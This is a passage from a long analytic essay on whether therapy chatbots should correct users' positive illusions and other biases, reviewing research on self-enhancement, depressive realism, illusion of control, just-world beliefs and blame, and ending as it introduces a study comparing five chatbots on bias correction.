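The answer matters for a chatbot that corrects only inflated self-ratings. It would try to lower Oliver's rating of his work by four points and leave Nadia's alone. If accuracy were what helped people, Oliver would benefit. If inflation itself helped, he would lose something that no true belief could replace. If a favourable self-view is what helps, he would still lose something, but he could replace it by coming to think well of something he really does well, so his bias protects him only while he lacks such a belief.

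These results may not apply equally to every kind of self-view. Many people care little about their vocabulary, and a person's belief that she is a good mother may matter more to her than her belief that she reasons well.

### Whether the belief comes first

Happy people may think well of themselves because they are happy. The longitudinal studies in the meta-analysis are some evidence that this isn't the whole explanation. Among people who started out equally well adjusted, those who self-enhanced more were slightly better adjusted later (.14).

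There is also evidence that well-being increases self-enhancement. Dufner, Reitz and Zander (2015), in *Antecedents, consequences, and mechanisms*, followed 709 German schoolchildren, about 12 years old on average, over one school year. Children who overrated their academic ability were later happier and more popular, but happy and popular children also went on to overrate themselves more. Self-esteem accounted for the links between self-enhancement and well-being in both directions, which fits the finding that a favourable self-view matters more than an inflated one. A child who came to think less of her schoolwork might well have stayed happy if she had kept her self-esteem. Self-esteem did not explain the links with popularity, so overrating oneself may have social effects that work in some other way.

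Studies like this can't rule out a third factor, such as encouraging parents who make a child both confident and happy. Not all of them favour self-enhancement, either. Taylor and colleagues describe a 2001 study by Robins and Beer in which people who overrated their performance or academic ability felt better at first. Over time, their self-esteem fell and they lost interest in the task as they realised they weren't doing as well as they had thought. If Oliver will be corrected at his next few appraisals anyway, a chatbot that corrects him earlier and more gently might spare him some disappointment.

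Experiments are better at showing cause, but they are brief. In 1982, McFarland and Ross gave people a task, arranged for them to succeed or fail, and steered them towards crediting or blaming either themselves or the task. After failure, those who blamed the task were in a better mood than those who blamed themselves. The researchers had in effect taken an excuse away from some people and left it with others, which few experiments have done. A chatbot that questioned Oliver's excuses would do much the same. But because the researchers had arranged the failures, the people who blamed the task were largely right. The experiment therefore shows that a favourable explanation can lift people's mood, but it is weak evidence about false explanations.

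The experimental evidence is better for the illusion of control. Taylor and Brown cite studies of stressful medical procedures in which some patients were helped to feel more in control. These patients coped better than the others, even when the control was largely imaginary, so a partly false belief seems to have helped. However, the researchers gave patients a sense of control for the length of a procedure, whereas a chatbot would take away a belief that someone may have held for years.

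Newer work, including the 2026 experiment by Mayer and colleagues, has not filled this gap. Correcting a bias could certainly hurt. According to the Max Planck Society's *How Well Do People Know Themselves*, people who become too aware that they are impulsive or unreliable may become distressed. But people who are distressed on the day of a correction may be no worse off a month later, and the later result determines whether the bias was protecting them.

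### How large an illusion can be

In 1994, Taylor and Brown stressed that they had defended only moderate illusions. They accepted that extreme ones may be harmful, and that delusions of grandeur are a sign of mental illness. They also said that nobody had shown illusions to be necessary for mental health. They thought illusions usually stay mild because other people tolerate only a little self-flattery.

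The psychologist Roy Baumeister had already suggested an "optimal margin of illusion", a point up to which illusions help and beyond which they harm. Taylor and Brown mention some early studies that supported this, on mothers' confidence in their parenting and on ex-smokers' confidence that they could recover from a lapse. In both cases, people with moderate illusions did best, and the benefit did not hold at high levels.

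Later attempts to find such a point have mostly failed. In the 2003 study, Taylor and colleagues tested whether mental health fell again among the strongest self-enhancers. The benefit levelled off on a few measures. The clinician's ratings suggested a downturn at the extremes, but this depended on three participants. The sample was 92 people with no serious mental health problems, who were unlikely to have harmful illusions, so the failure to find them is weak evidence that they are rare. The much larger study by Humberg and colleagues provides stronger evidence against an optimal margin. Dufner and colleagues could not test the idea in their meta-analysis because too few studies had tested for a curved relationship. They also excluded clinical samples, where the most extreme illusions might be found.

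None of this gives a designer a threshold, such as allowing users to overrate themselves by one point out of ten but not by four. There may not be one, because the harm an illusion does depends on what the person does with it. In their 1988 article, Taylor and Brown noted that illusions might lead people to choose careers that don't suit them, persist with hopeless tasks, neglect their health or fail to prepare for a flood. Slightly underestimating the need to see a doctor could be more dangerous than greatly overrating one's sense of humour. Questionnaires about happiness would also miss many of these risks until the harm occurred.

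Adjustment also depends on what the illusion is about. Taylor and Brown noted that patients who believe they can cure a disease that is clearly advancing are sometimes poorly adjusted. Most chronically ill patients instead believe they can control their symptoms or daily lives, over which they usually do have some control. This belief tends to go with better adjustment, even as their disease gets worse.

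People also seem to relax their positive illusions at useful moments. Taylor and Gollwitzer (1995) found that the illusions were weaker while people were still deciding on a course of action than after they had chosen one. People need to know the odds while they are deciding, and afterwards they need the motivation to carry on. The office manager could use an accurate view of her work while she decides whether to apply for the promotion, but a flattering view would probably serve her better on the morning of the interview.

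## Whether depressed people see more accurately

If positive illusions protect people, those who lack them should be worse off, and for a while psychologists seemed to have found such a group in depressed people. Depressive realism is the hypothesis that depressed people judge some matters more accurately than people who aren't depressed. Taylor and Brown eventually said that their theory did not depend on it, but it still matters for therapy chatbots because, if it is true, a chatbot that makes its users more accurate might also make them more depressed.

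The hypothesis also conflicts with the reasoning behind cognitive restructuring, which assumes that depressed people are usually like Leo, whose low opinion of his work is unfair, rather than Petra, whose is accurate.

### The button and the light

In 1979, the psychologists Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson tested the theory that depressed people underestimate their influence over events. They divided students into depressed and non-depressed groups using a symptom questionnaire, then gave each student a button and a green light. In each round, the student chose whether to press the button, and the light then came on or stayed off. Afterwards, the students judged how much they had controlled the light.

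The researchers had fixed the true amount of control in advance. The measure is the contingency, Δ*P*, which is the probability that the light comes on after a press minus the probability that it comes on without one. Venkatesh, Moulds and Mitchell (2018), in *Testing for Depressive Realism in a Clinically Depressed Sample*, used a version with 40 rounds in which the light came on 30 times, in random order, whatever the participant did. Someone who pressed in half of the rounds would typically see something like this:

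| | Light came on | Light stayed off |
|---|---|---|
| Pressed | 15 | 5 |
| Did not press | 15 | 5 |

Δ*P* = 15/(15 + 5) − 15/(15 + 5) = 0.75 − 0.75 = 0

The participant has no control over the light, so the right answer on a scale from 0 to 100 is 0. People understandably answer higher, because the light came on after three quarters of their presses. They will notice that it came on just as often when they didn't press only if they pay equal attention to those rounds.

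When the button had no effect, Alloy and Abramson's non-depressed students overestimated their control if the light came on often or if they wanted it to come on. The depressed students rated their control closer to zero, though not quite at zero. They also judged their control accurately in problems where the button did make a difference. This is stronger evidence of realism than the first result alone, because a person who always doubts her own influence will look accurate whenever she has none.

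Other researchers have since suggested that depressed people might do well at this task without being better judges. Msetfi and colleagues offer an explanation based on the pauses between rounds. During a pause nobody presses and the light is off, so a participant might count each pause as another round in which not pressing led to no light. With 40 pauses, the second fraction in the calculation falls from 15/20 to 15/60, and Δ*P* rises from 0 to 0.5. On this account, non-depressed people count the pauses, while brooding keeps depressed people from doing so. Consistent with this, the study found a difference between the groups with long pauses but not with short ones.

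Blanco and colleagues proposed instead that depressed people press the button less. Someone who presses in only 12 of the 40 rounds will see the light follow a press about 9 times instead of 15. She still has no control over the light, but she sees fewer coincidences that could mislead her. If either explanation is right, the depressed students were accurate because of how they spent their time in the experiment, and there is little reason to expect the same accuracy elsewhere in their lives.

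### Attempts to repeat the result

Moore and Fresco pooled 75 studies of depressive realism in 2012 and found that depressed people were less positively biased than non-depressed people by only 0.07 standard deviations. If you picked one person at random from each group, the depressed person would be the less positively biased of the two about 52% of the time. Venkatesh and colleagues report that, in the same meta-analysis, depressed people overestimated their control almost as much as non-depressed people did, by 0.53 standard deviations compared with 0.60.

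Many studies of depressive realism, including the original one, used students' questionnaire scores to measure depression. Venkatesh and colleagues instead interviewed their participants and compared 28 people who met the criteria for a current major depressive episode with 39 who did not. To make the effect as likely as possible to appear, they used long, 15-second pauses and asked half of each group to dwell on the causes and meaning of their feelings before the task. The other half pictured neutral things, such as the layout of a classroom.

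Both groups overestimated their control, whichever instructions they had followed. The depressed participants gave somewhat lower ratings, but the difference was not significant. The researchers correctly concluded that they had failed to find depressive realism, but their study was too small to rule it out. The 95% confidence interval ran from a small difference against realism (−0.19) to a large one in favour of it (0.80). When they excluded people who had pressed unusually often or unusually rarely, the interval was centred close to zero (−0.63 to 0.57). Their evidence that clinically depressed people have an illusion of control is much stronger than their evidence that the illusion is as large as other people's.

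In *Sadder ≠ Wiser*, Dev, Moore and colleagues (2022) ran a larger, preregistered test with 246 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers and 134 undergraduates. Participants did a version of the button task and a task measuring overconfidence, and answered questionnaires about depression and anxiety. Those with more depressive symptoms were not more accurate on either task. In the online sample, people with more symptoms overestimated their control, though Tech Explorist reports that anxiety may have been the cause. Among the students, symptoms did not predict any particular bias.

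Alloy did not accept that this was a direct replication. In Jordan News' *Sadder but wiser?*, she pointed out that Dev and colleagues had repeated only the second of the four original experiments, the one with the weakest results. They had measured depression some time before the task, so participants' moods could have changed in between. They had also asked throughout the task how likely the light was to come on after a press, whereas she and Abramson had waited until the end to ask. And their non-depressed participants showed no illusion of control, which she considered unusual.

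The last two objections are the most serious, and they may be connected. Participants who repeatedly estimate how often the light follows a press will probably think harder about what the button does, and that could dispel the illusion. If non-depressed people have no illusion, depressed people can't be more realistic by being free of it. But Venkatesh and colleagues avoided most of Alloy's objections. They asked about control only at the end, measured depression in the same session and found a clear illusion in the non-depressed group. They still found no significant difference between the groups, but their study was small.

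Even while defending the effect, Alloy told the reporter that "it simply isn't true that depressed people are more accurate" in how they perceive the world, and that the effect occurs only under certain conditions. Because it depends on how long the pauses are and when the researcher asks the question, it gives chatbot designers little reason to worry about correcting a user's beliefs about her job or her marriage.

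### Good news and bad news

The button task is about control over something trivial. Other research examines how people revise their expectations of the future, which is closer to what happens in cognitive restructuring. In *Losing the rose tinted glasses*, Garrett and colleagues (2014) scanned the brains of 15 unmedicated depressed patients and 14 healthy people while they considered 80 unpleasant events, such as a burglary at home. For each event, participants estimated their own chance of experiencing it and then saw the average probability for someone living in similar circumstances. Later they estimated their own chance again.

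Suppose a participant puts her risk of burglary at 40% and learns that the average is 30%. This is good news, and she lowers her estimate to 33%. She puts her risk of a car accident at 20%, learns that the average is also 30%, and raises her estimate to 23%. Both estimates were 10 points from the average, but she moved 7 points after the good news and only 3 after the bad. Researchers call this optimistic belief updating. Someone who did it repeatedly would become too optimistic even if all the information she received was accurate.

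Thirteen of the 14 healthy participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad news. Nine of the 15 depressed patients did the same, but on average the patients showed no significant difference. The two groups revised about equally after good news, but the patients revised more than the healthy participants after bad news, although they remembered the probabilities no better. Korn and colleagues had earlier found a similar lack of optimism in depressed people who were in hospital and taking medication.

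Garrett and colleagues describe the patients' updating as unbiased, but a person can respond evenly to good and bad news and still have inaccurate beliefs. Nobody knew the participants' real risks. Twelve of the 15 patients had only mild or moderate depression, and the researchers note that severely depressed people often have negative biases.

Critics have also argued that the task can make sensible people look optimistic. Suppose a woman lives in a secure building. She thinks the average risk of burglary is 30% and that hers is two thirds of that, so she answers 20%. The researchers then tell her that the average is 25%. Because 25 is higher than 20, they record this as bad news and expect her to raise her estimate. But the average is lower than she thought, so she reasonably lowers her estimate to about 17%. In the data, she appears to have ignored bad news, or even to have changed her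 estimate in the wrong direction.

The same mistake can happen in reverse with people who think their risk is above average. The two kinds of error probably aren't equally common, so they wouldn't cancel out. For many misfortunes, a few people at high risk pull up the average, so most people's risk really is below it. The task will then underestimate how well people respond to bad news, and a group of accurate reasoners will seem biased towards optimism.

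One way to check is to ask about pleasant events as well. An optimist should revise her estimates more after good news, which means raising them for pleasant events and lowering them for unpleasant ones such as burglary. People who simply lower estimates more readily than they raise them will look optimistic about burglaries and pessimistic about holidays. One team found this pattern in healthy people. Other researchers objected that the team had used made-up averages and some very common events, such as going to one's favourite restaurant. Using real probabilities, they found optimism about both kinds of event, but another study found it only for unpleasant ones.

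*Is depression associated with reduced optimistic belief updating?* (Hobbs, Vozarova and colleagues, 2022) was the first independent attempt to replicate the result in depression. The team included Punit Shah, who had been one of the task's main critics. They recruited people online, aiming for 54 with moderately severe or severe symptoms and 54 with almost none, and asked them about 40 unpleasant and 40 pleasant events. They replicated the original result for unpleasant events. Healthy participants revised their estimates more after good news than after bad, and depressed participants did not. The results for pleasant events were inconclusive, though the two groups seemed to revise their estimates in much the same way.

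This makes it likely that the difference between the groups is real, but it doesn't explain it. The critics' argument could account for it if healthy people tend to think they are at below-average risk and depressed people don't, since only the healthy group would then look optimistic. In Garrett and colleagues' study, the two groups started with almost identical estimates, which counts against this explanation, but the groups were very small. However, using a different task, Gagne and colleagues (2022), in *Biased belief priors versus biased belief updating*, found that depression was associated with lower expectations before people received any feedback, while biased revision was associated with anxiety.

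Researchers also disagree about which kind of news depressed people treat differently. Garrett and colleagues found a difference in how they respond to bad news, but Hobbs and colleagues conclude that they respond less to good news. This matters because people who give bad news its full weight may simply be realistic, while people who give good news too little weight will become too pessimistic.

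### Predictions and what happened next

The simplest way to find out whether people's expectations are realistic is to wait and see what happens. Maffly-Kipp, Strunk and colleagues did this in *Learning from experience*, published in Behaviour Research and Therapy. According to Dolan (2026), in *Depression is linked to a genuine pessimistic bias*, they recruited 372 adults with either very low or highly elevated depressive symptoms. Participants estimated the chance that each of 20 pleasant and 20 unpleasant everyday events, such as receiving a gift or getting a headache, would happen to them in the coming month. They also reported which of the events had happened in the past month. Participants repeated the survey one and two months later, so the researchers could compare their predictions with what they later reported.

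People with high levels of depression underestimated how often pleasant events would happen to them, while people with low levels overestimated it. Depressed participants were also less accurate about unpleasant events, although their errors did not consistently go in one direction.

Depressed participants did experience fewer pleasant events, so they had some reason to expect fewer. Suppose pleasant events happen 40% of the time to a typical participant with few symptoms and 30% of the time to a typical depressed one. A depressed person who predicts 30% is realistic, even though her prediction is lower than other people's. The depressed participants in this study were too pessimistic, as if they had predicted 20%. Researchers who compared only the two groups' expectations could not tell whether the depressed group was realistic or too pessimistic, and neither could a chatbot that assumed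 every user's life was about equally pleasant.

The researchers relied on participants to report what had happened to them, which could have distorted the results. But if depressed people tend to forget pleasant events, they will have reported too few of them, and their predictions will have looked more realistic than they were. The true bias would then be larger than the researchers found. A more serious limitation is that people seldom think about events such as gifts and headaches in percentages.

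The study also found, unexpectedly, that depressed participants were more likely than others to raise their expectations for the following month after something pleasant happened. But they had often lowered them again by the third survey, while their revised expectations of unpleasant events tended to last. Maffly-Kipp suggested that this could contribute to "cycles of hope and disappointment".

Other researchers have found that depressed people can accept good news without drawing a wider conclusion from it. Kube and colleagues, in the Association for Psychological Science's *Depression May Cause Us to View Success as an Exception*, gave people positive feedback on a task. Those with depression came to expect more of themselves at that task but had difficulty applying what they had learned to anything else. Similarly, Phon-Amnuaisuk et al. (2026) report that feeling confident about individual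 answers did less to raise overall self-confidence in people with more depressive symptoms.

The office manager might have the same difficulty. If she is depressed, she may accept that she delivered four reports on time and still think she ruins everything, because she regards the reports as exceptions. Or she may give up the thought today and return to it next month. A chatbot that counted the first session as a success would miss either problem.

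### Whether accuracy could cause depression

Even if a large new study found that depressed people were more accurate about control after all, it wouldn't show that accuracy had made them depressed. Depression might make people accurate, for instance by making them press the button less often. Or both could have the same cause. Someone who has lost her job and fallen ill may be depressed about it and also realistic about how little she controls. In either case, giving depressed people an illusion of control wouldn't cure them, and giving contented people an accurate view wouldn't necessarily make them depressed. None of the studies of depressive realism described here made people more accurate to see whether their mood got worse.

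Depressed people could also seem accurate because accuracy lies between optimism and pessimism. In the 2026 study, people with few symptoms expected too many pleasant events and people with many symptoms expected too few. If expectations fall steadily as depression gets worse, there must be some level at which they are about right. Researchers who happened to recruit people at that level would find them realistic, but those people would have no special insight and would become less accurate if their depression deepened. This might explain why Garrett and colleagues' patients, most of whom were not severely depressed, seemed unbiased. It can't be the full explanation, since Hobbs and colleagues found much the same with more severe symptoms, although nobody could check the estimates in that task against what later happened.

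For people whose depression involves a negative bias, a more accurate view is also a more positive one, as with "I ruin everything". Correcting the bias should make them feel better if it helped cause their depression. If it was only a symptom, they may feel much the same, but the correction is unlikely to hurt them in the way the original warning suggests.

The risk is greater for users who aren't depressed. In the 2026 study, people with few symptoms were the ones who expected too much, so a chatbot that corrected their predictions would usually tell them to expect less. People who recover from depression may eventually face the same risk. A chatbot that helped a depressed user reach an accurate view would leave her less optimistic than most people who have never been depressed. If she later became as optimistic as they are, the same chatbot might start trying to lower her expectations.

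## How the same bias can help one person and harm another

A designer may want a chatbot to correct a depressed user's pessimism but leave her optimism alone once she has recovered. The simplest way to tell which beliefs to leave alone would be a list of biases to correct and biases to protect. Three of the biases on which Rządeczka and colleagues graded chatbots are good tests of whether anyone could write such a list: the illusion of control, the belief that the world is just, and the habit of blaming circumstances or other people.

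### Luck mistaken for skill

The psychologist Ellen Langer named the illusion of control in the 1970s. *Who Do I (Not) Ask to Play my Lottery?* quotes her definition, "an expectancy of personal success inappropriately higher than the objective probability would warrant". In her best-known experiment, office workers bought one-dollar lottery tickets. Some chose their ticket and others received one. When asked later what they would sell it for, those who had chosen wanted nearly nine dollars on average and the others about two, although every ticket had the same chance of winning. Langer thought people make this mistake when a game of chance looks like a game of skill.

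As in the experiments with the button and the light, the illusion is stronger when people want an outcome and it happens often. *Perceiving Control Over Aversive and Fearful Events* gives the example of someone who presses a lift's call button several times and feels that the lift came sooner because of it.

Psychologists have usually interpreted the illusion as self-serving. If they are right, people who merely watch should not have it. *Illusions of causality* describes one of the few experiments that tested this. The illusion was stronger when the possible cause was the participants' own behaviour, but the researchers did not report how often those participants had acted. People who act more often see more coincidences, so the illusion may be an ordinary mistake about cause and effect that happens to be pleasant. It could still protect people, because whether it does depends on what happens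 to them without it.

*Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* reports that psychologists see the illusion of control as protective, as Taylor and Brown did, but gambling researchers see it as part of an illness. According to *Feasibility, Acceptance, and Safety of Metacognitive Training for Problem and Pathological Gamblers*, such distortions keep people gambling during a session, bring them back for another, and predict relapse after treatment.

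*Between inclusion and risk* measured the illusion in young people with motor disabilities. The average score was 1.9 among those without gambling problems, 2.7 among those with moderate problems and 3.5 among those with severe ones. This doesn't show that the illusion caused the problems, since someone who has lost a lot of money has a motive to believe she can win it back. *Longitudinal Changes in Gambling, Buying and Materialism in Adolescents* cites studies in which the illusion and gambling problems seemed to make each other worse, and one study that found no link.

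Serafim, Sans and Gunnoo (2026), in *Beyond cognitive distortions*, studied what might connect mistaken beliefs about gambling to gambling problems in 630 gamblers. The illusion of control was linked to an obsessive passion for gambling, which in turn was linked to more severe problems. But the belief that one can predict wins, which is just as mistaken in a game of chance, was linked to less severe problems among people whose enthusiasm for gambling fitted the rest of their lives.

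Suppose a slot machine pays back an average of 90p for every pound staked, and a player thinks she does better when she presses the button at the right moment. If she stakes £10 a week, she can expect to lose £1 a week and have some fun. If she stakes £500 a week because of her belief, she can expect to lose £50. Her belief is equally false in both cases, but she risks far more in the second.

### Control in serious illness

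Taylor, Lichtman and Wood (1984), in *Attributions, Beliefs About Control, and Adjustment to Breast Cancer*, interviewed 78 women about whether they or anyone else could control the course of their cancer. The researchers measured adjustment by combining the women's own answers with ratings by their doctors and interviewers. The table gives average adjustment in standard deviations above or below the sample mean.

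| | Strong belief in others' control | Weak belief in others' control |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong belief in own control** | 0.37 (29 women) | −0.23 (11 women) |
| **Weak belief in own control** | −0.13 (20 women) | −0.62 (12 women) |

Even after the researchers allowed for prognosis, women who believed that others could control their illness tended to be better adjusted, as did women who believed they could control it themselves. By "others", most meant their doctors and treatments. Women who trusted mainly in others were about as well adjusted as those who trusted mainly in themselves, though the groups were small. So a patient who gave up an exaggerated belief in her own influence might lose little if she had confidence in her treatment, and that confidence could be well founded.

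It is also unclear how many of the women had an illusion. Nearly half of those who felt in control said it was because they were following their treatment, which is a sensible reason. Others credited a calmer attitude or a new diet. Belief in their own control was just as strongly related to adjustment whichever reason they gave. As with Nadia and Oliver, the favourable belief seems to help whether or not it is true.

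But if the belief is false, the course of the illness may eventually show that. The best evidence is indirect. *Longitudinal Trends in Illness Perception and Depression* followed women through hormone therapy for breast cancer. Those who felt most in control before treatment were more depressed a year later, as were those who felt least in control by then. The researchers had not expected the first result. One possible explanation, which they suggest, is that women who had expected to be in control felt guilty when they could not prevent side effects. If so, the belief made a bad outcome worse.

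This could also explain why it seems safer for patients to believe they can control their symptoms or daily lives than to believe they can cure the disease, since patients whose cancer spreads can still make choices about how they spend their days.

*Physical function and quality of well-being in fibromyalgia* describes a related idea, the goodness-of-fit hypothesis. It predicts that people cope better by working on a problem when they see it as controllable, and by managing their feelings when they see it as uncontrollable. The hypothesis concerns how controllable a situation seems, which may differ from how controllable it is. A patient with an illusion of control may exhaust herself trying to change something she can't. If she instead thinks nothing can be done when treatment would help, she may not seek it, and a chatbot should try to raise her sense of control.

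### Whom the world is fair to

The psychologist Melvin Lerner argued that people need to believe that everyone gets what they deserve in order to feel safe and confident about the future. In a 1966 experiment, he and Carolyn Simmons had students watch a woman who appeared to be receiving painful electric shocks. Most students who were able to have her rewarded instead did so. Those who could not help her, and who expected her suffering to continue, tended to think less of her.

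Lerner's theory explains this as a way to keep believing that the world is fair. People can restore justice by helping the victim. *Is It Fair to Kill One to Save Five?* explains that when helping is impossible or would require sacrifice, they may instead decide that the victim is a bad person or brought the suffering on herself, which makes it seem deserved and preserves their belief. *Victims, Vignettes, and Videos* found that people think even less of innocent victims when the situation has more emotional impact, although nearly all the research has used Western samples.

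Psychologists now distinguish the belief that the world is fair to oneself from the belief that it is fair to people in general. *The Role of Just World Beliefs in Responding to the COVID-19 Pandemic* reports that researchers have mostly linked the general belief to discrimination and harsher attitudes towards victims of injustice, and the personal belief to helpfulness. A designer might conclude that a chatbot should protect the personal belief and correct the general one.

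*Just-World Beliefs, System Justification, and Their Relationship with People's Health-Related Well-Being*, a narrative review, found that both beliefs were associated with better well-being. Someone who thinks the poor deserve their poverty may feel fine because her belief harms other people rather than her. If a chatbot is designed only to improve her mental health, there is little reason for it to challenge that belief.

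The personal belief in a just world may not be a bias. *Catastrophizing Mediates the Relationship Between the Personal Belief in a Just World* notes that psychologists often call it a positive illusion, but that it may reflect people's real experience. People whose families, teachers and employers have treated them well have good reason to expect fair treatment, and being treated well probably also makes them happier.

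Even when the belief is false, its effects depend on the situation. *Subjective Well-Being From a Just-World Perspective* explains that people with a strong just-world belief may play down an injustice, forgive it or avoid brooding on it. This probably helps them when a colleague is rude but harms them when an employer doesn't pay their wages.

### The survivor of an assault

Suppose a woman has always believed that bad things happen to people who deserve them, and this belief helps her feel safe. When a friend tells her about being assaulted, she wonders what the friend did to provoke it. *Personal Traits of the People Who Help* describes this response in bystanders to violence against women and notes that blaming the victim can affect whether they help. At this stage, the belief comforts the woman and leaves her friend with less support.

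Then a man she knows assaults her after a party. Her belief that people get what they deserve implies that she deserved this. The same belief now harms her, because she can either keep it and condemn herself or give it up and fear that the same thing could happen again.

A chatbot might tell her that terrible things happen at random and could happen to anyone. That might relieve her guilt, but it could also frighten her, and it leaves out the man who chose to assault her. It would be more accurate to say that he is responsible and she is not. She would then have no reason to condemn herself and would not have to conclude that nobody can be trusted.

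She may also think, "I should never have accepted a lift from him." Malcarne (1995) describes the psychologist Ronnie Janoff-Bulman's distinction between blaming one's behaviour and blaming one's character. Behaviour can change, so this thought might leave her feeling more able to avoid another assault than "I am the kind of person this happens to" would. But she would still be blaming herself for what he did. She can decide to be more careful about lifts without accepting any of the blame.

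Her belief that other people usually treat her fairly is partly true if her friends have supported her, and she may need it. But the belief could put her in danger if she still sees the man and trusts him to behave better.

### Someone else's fault

Oliver rates his work at 8, but his appraisals rate it at 4. If he blames a bad result on a slow computer, he may feel better, but he risks learning less from the result, like the students who blamed the computer in the experiment by Mayer and colleagues.

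If Oliver adjusted his self-rating as those students adjusted their predictions, closing about a quarter of the gap after each appraisal, he would rate himself at about 5 after five appraisals. If he found an excuse each time and adjusted half as much, he would still rate himself at about 6. With annual appraisals, that is five years in which he might have asked for training. These numbers are only an illustration, since the students were guessing the heights of houses, not judging their careers. If his computer really is slow, the excuse is correct, and he would do better to ask for a new computer.

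Blaming a person may be worse than blaming a computer. Taylor and her colleagues asked the women with breast cancer who or what was responsible for it. Some gave more than one answer: 41% named themselves, 49% chance, 28% the environment and 10% another person. Blaming chance or the environment had no clear relationship with adjustment. Women who put more blame on another person were less well adjusted (a correlation of −.29, or −.24 allowing for prognosis). An earlier study of people paralysed in accidents had found the same link.

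The women who blamed someone were mostly angry with a doctor for not giving the right treatment in time, or with a husband or former husband for causing them stress. That anger could damage relationships they needed. But women who were coping badly may have been more likely to look for someone to blame, and some doctors may have made mistakes.

Researchers have often linked self-blame to depression, but in this study it had no overall relationship with adjustment. Between about a year and a half and three years after surgery, women who blamed themselves more were better adjusted (.43). Before and after that period, the relationship was slightly negative and not significant. The samples were small, so this pattern could be due to chance.

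The test user whom Rządeczka and colleagues invented blames other people's failings on their character and her own on circumstances. It makes sense for a chatbot to question that. But a chatbot that discouraged all users from blaming other people would harm the assault survivor, who needs to blame the person responsible for the assault.

### What decides whether a bias helps

In all these cases, the effect of the bias depends on what the person could do instead, how wrong the belief is, who suffers from the mistake and how soon the person discovers it.

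| | Illusion of control | Just-world belief | Blaming others or circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can action change the outcome?** | A lucky charm does little harm if nothing else would help, but a lot if it replaces treatment | Trust in fairness may help someone persevere, or stop her leaving a bad employer | An excuse costs little if the failure was unavoidable, but otherwise delays improvement |
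| **How large is the error?** | "I can ease my symptoms" is safer than "I can cure this" | "People are usually fair to me" is safer than "Victims deserve it" | "I was partly unlucky" is safer than "It is never my fault" |
| **Who bears the cost?** | The gambler, and often her family | Victims, including the believer if she becomes one | The person blamed, and anyone who relies on the work |
| **How soon does the person find out?** | At the next scan, or possibly never | Perhaps only after a misfortune | At the next appraisal, if she accepts it |

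Correcting a false belief early can prevent a lot of damage if the truth would change what someone does. But if the person would act the same either way, the belief may comfort them for life as long as it is never refuted.

Frequent feedback may not correct a belief either. A gambler may learn less from 100 bets in an evening than a cancer patient learns from a single scan. If she bets on red at a European roulette table, she wins on 18 of the 37 numbers and loses about 2.7% of each stake on average. After 100 equal bets, she still has a better than one in three chance of being ahead. If she has a system, she may well conclude that it works.

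The conditions can also conflict. A patient with incurable cancer who thinks she can stop it may have no better treatment to pursue, and her belief may harm no one. But the error is large, and her next scan could show that she is wrong. Whether the belief protects her depends on how much comfort it gives her until then, how badly she takes the news, and whether she wanted that time to say goodbye or make a will.

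### Whether evolution favoured false beliefs

There is an evolutionary argument that some biases help people in general. If natural selection favoured certain false beliefs, those beliefs must have been useful often enough to spread. McKay and Dennett (2009) looked for such beliefs in *The Evolution of Misbelief* and concluded that positive illusions were the only good candidates.

McKay and Dennett set a strict test, in which the false belief itself had to do some good. A smoke detector that sometimes goes off by mistake is better than one that misses fires, but the false alarms are useless, and a detector that caught every fire without them would be better still. In the same way, a tendency to overestimate danger could be useful even though each false belief it produced was a nuisance. An animal could also avoid danger by acting cautiously without believing anything false.

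McKay and Dennett thought positive illusions met this standard partly because of research on health. In a study of men with AIDS in the late 1980s, those who realistically accepted their death typically died nine months earlier than those who did not, even after the researchers accounted for age, symptoms and time since diagnosis. McKay and Dennett also cited evidence that most people rate their partners and children above average, which may help couples stay together and care for their children.

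They did not think falsehood made these beliefs useful. A father who thinks his daughter is unusually clever may look after her better whether or not he is right. "Adaptive" beliefs are those that help people leave more descendants, which does not necessarily make them good for mental health. An anxious parent may leave more descendants than a contented one.

Several researchers replied in the same journal. The psychologist David Dunning objected that the best evidence came from extreme situations such as terminal illness. He argued that in other situations positive illusions are often harmful. People with high blood pressure ignore their doctors because they think they know how to treat themselves, and teenage girls who are confident of their knowledge of contraception are more likely to become pregnant within a year, regardless of how much they actually know. The psychologist Carol Dweck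 pointed out that the illusions are weaker or absent in some East Asian cultures. She thought evolution was more likely to have given people a readiness to learn whatever beliefs suit their surroundings.

The philosopher Owen Flanagan questioned whether many positive illusions are beliefs at all. A boxer who announces that he will win may only be hoping to, or trying to unsettle his opponent. Likewise, a user who tells a chatbot "I'm going to beat this" may not be making a prediction. Another philosopher, Ruth Millikan, argued in *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010) that even positive illusions may not have a function, because an error can be useful without that being the reason it is common.

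Wilson and Lynn (2010) thought that useful false beliefs were widespread but that positive illusions were a poor example. They cited a nine-year study of more than a thousand people with advanced head and neck cancer, in which hopeful patients lived no longer than those who were losing hope. This makes a general effect of attitude on survival less likely, but it doesn't refute the AIDS study, which concerned a different disease and a different attitude.

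McKay and Dennett replied that cultural differences were compatible with their theory, because genes and culture can evolve together. They also accepted that different situations may call for biases in different directions, and that more research was needed on where positive illusions occur. Even if their theory is right, a designer could not tell from it whether a belief that helped people's ancestors raise children will help a gambler.

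### Judging the situation

Whether a bias is protective therefore depends on the situation. The same bias may stop being protective when the situation changes, as it did for the woman who was assaulted. No kind of bias examined here is beneficial in every situation, although the original warning describes biases related to self-esteem as beneficial.

This makes the fourth premise, that designers can tell protective biases from harmful ones, harder to satisfy but not false. Designers can't rely on a list of biases, but some situations are clear enough to judge. A chatbot should tell a gambler who is borrowing money to test her betting system that the system doesn't work, and it should tell an assault survivor that she did not deserve the assault. It can probably leave alone a patient's belief that her diet is keeping her well if she takes her medication anyway.

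To tell these users apart, a chatbot would have to know about the debts, the assault and the medication. It can ask, but a gambler may well lie about her debts, and the patient may stop taking her medication a month after the conversation.

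## What chatbots correct and what they reinforce

A chatbot can remove a useful bias only if it questions the bias and the user then changes her mind. Researchers have mostly studied these two steps separately. Rządeczka and colleagues tested whether chatbots question biases, but their study had no users. Several newer experiments measured how users' opinions changed, but mainly to study the effects of a chatbot agreeing with people.

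### Six biases and five chatbots

Rządeczka and colleagues compared two therapeutic chatbots, Wysa and Youper, with three general-purpose models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Pro. For each of six biases, they invented a patient with a background and a main complaint and wrote five messages from that patient. In one message, a patient feels guilty about neglecting an old tablet computer and asks whether it is sad. A good reply would accept the guilt without suggesting that tablets have feelings.

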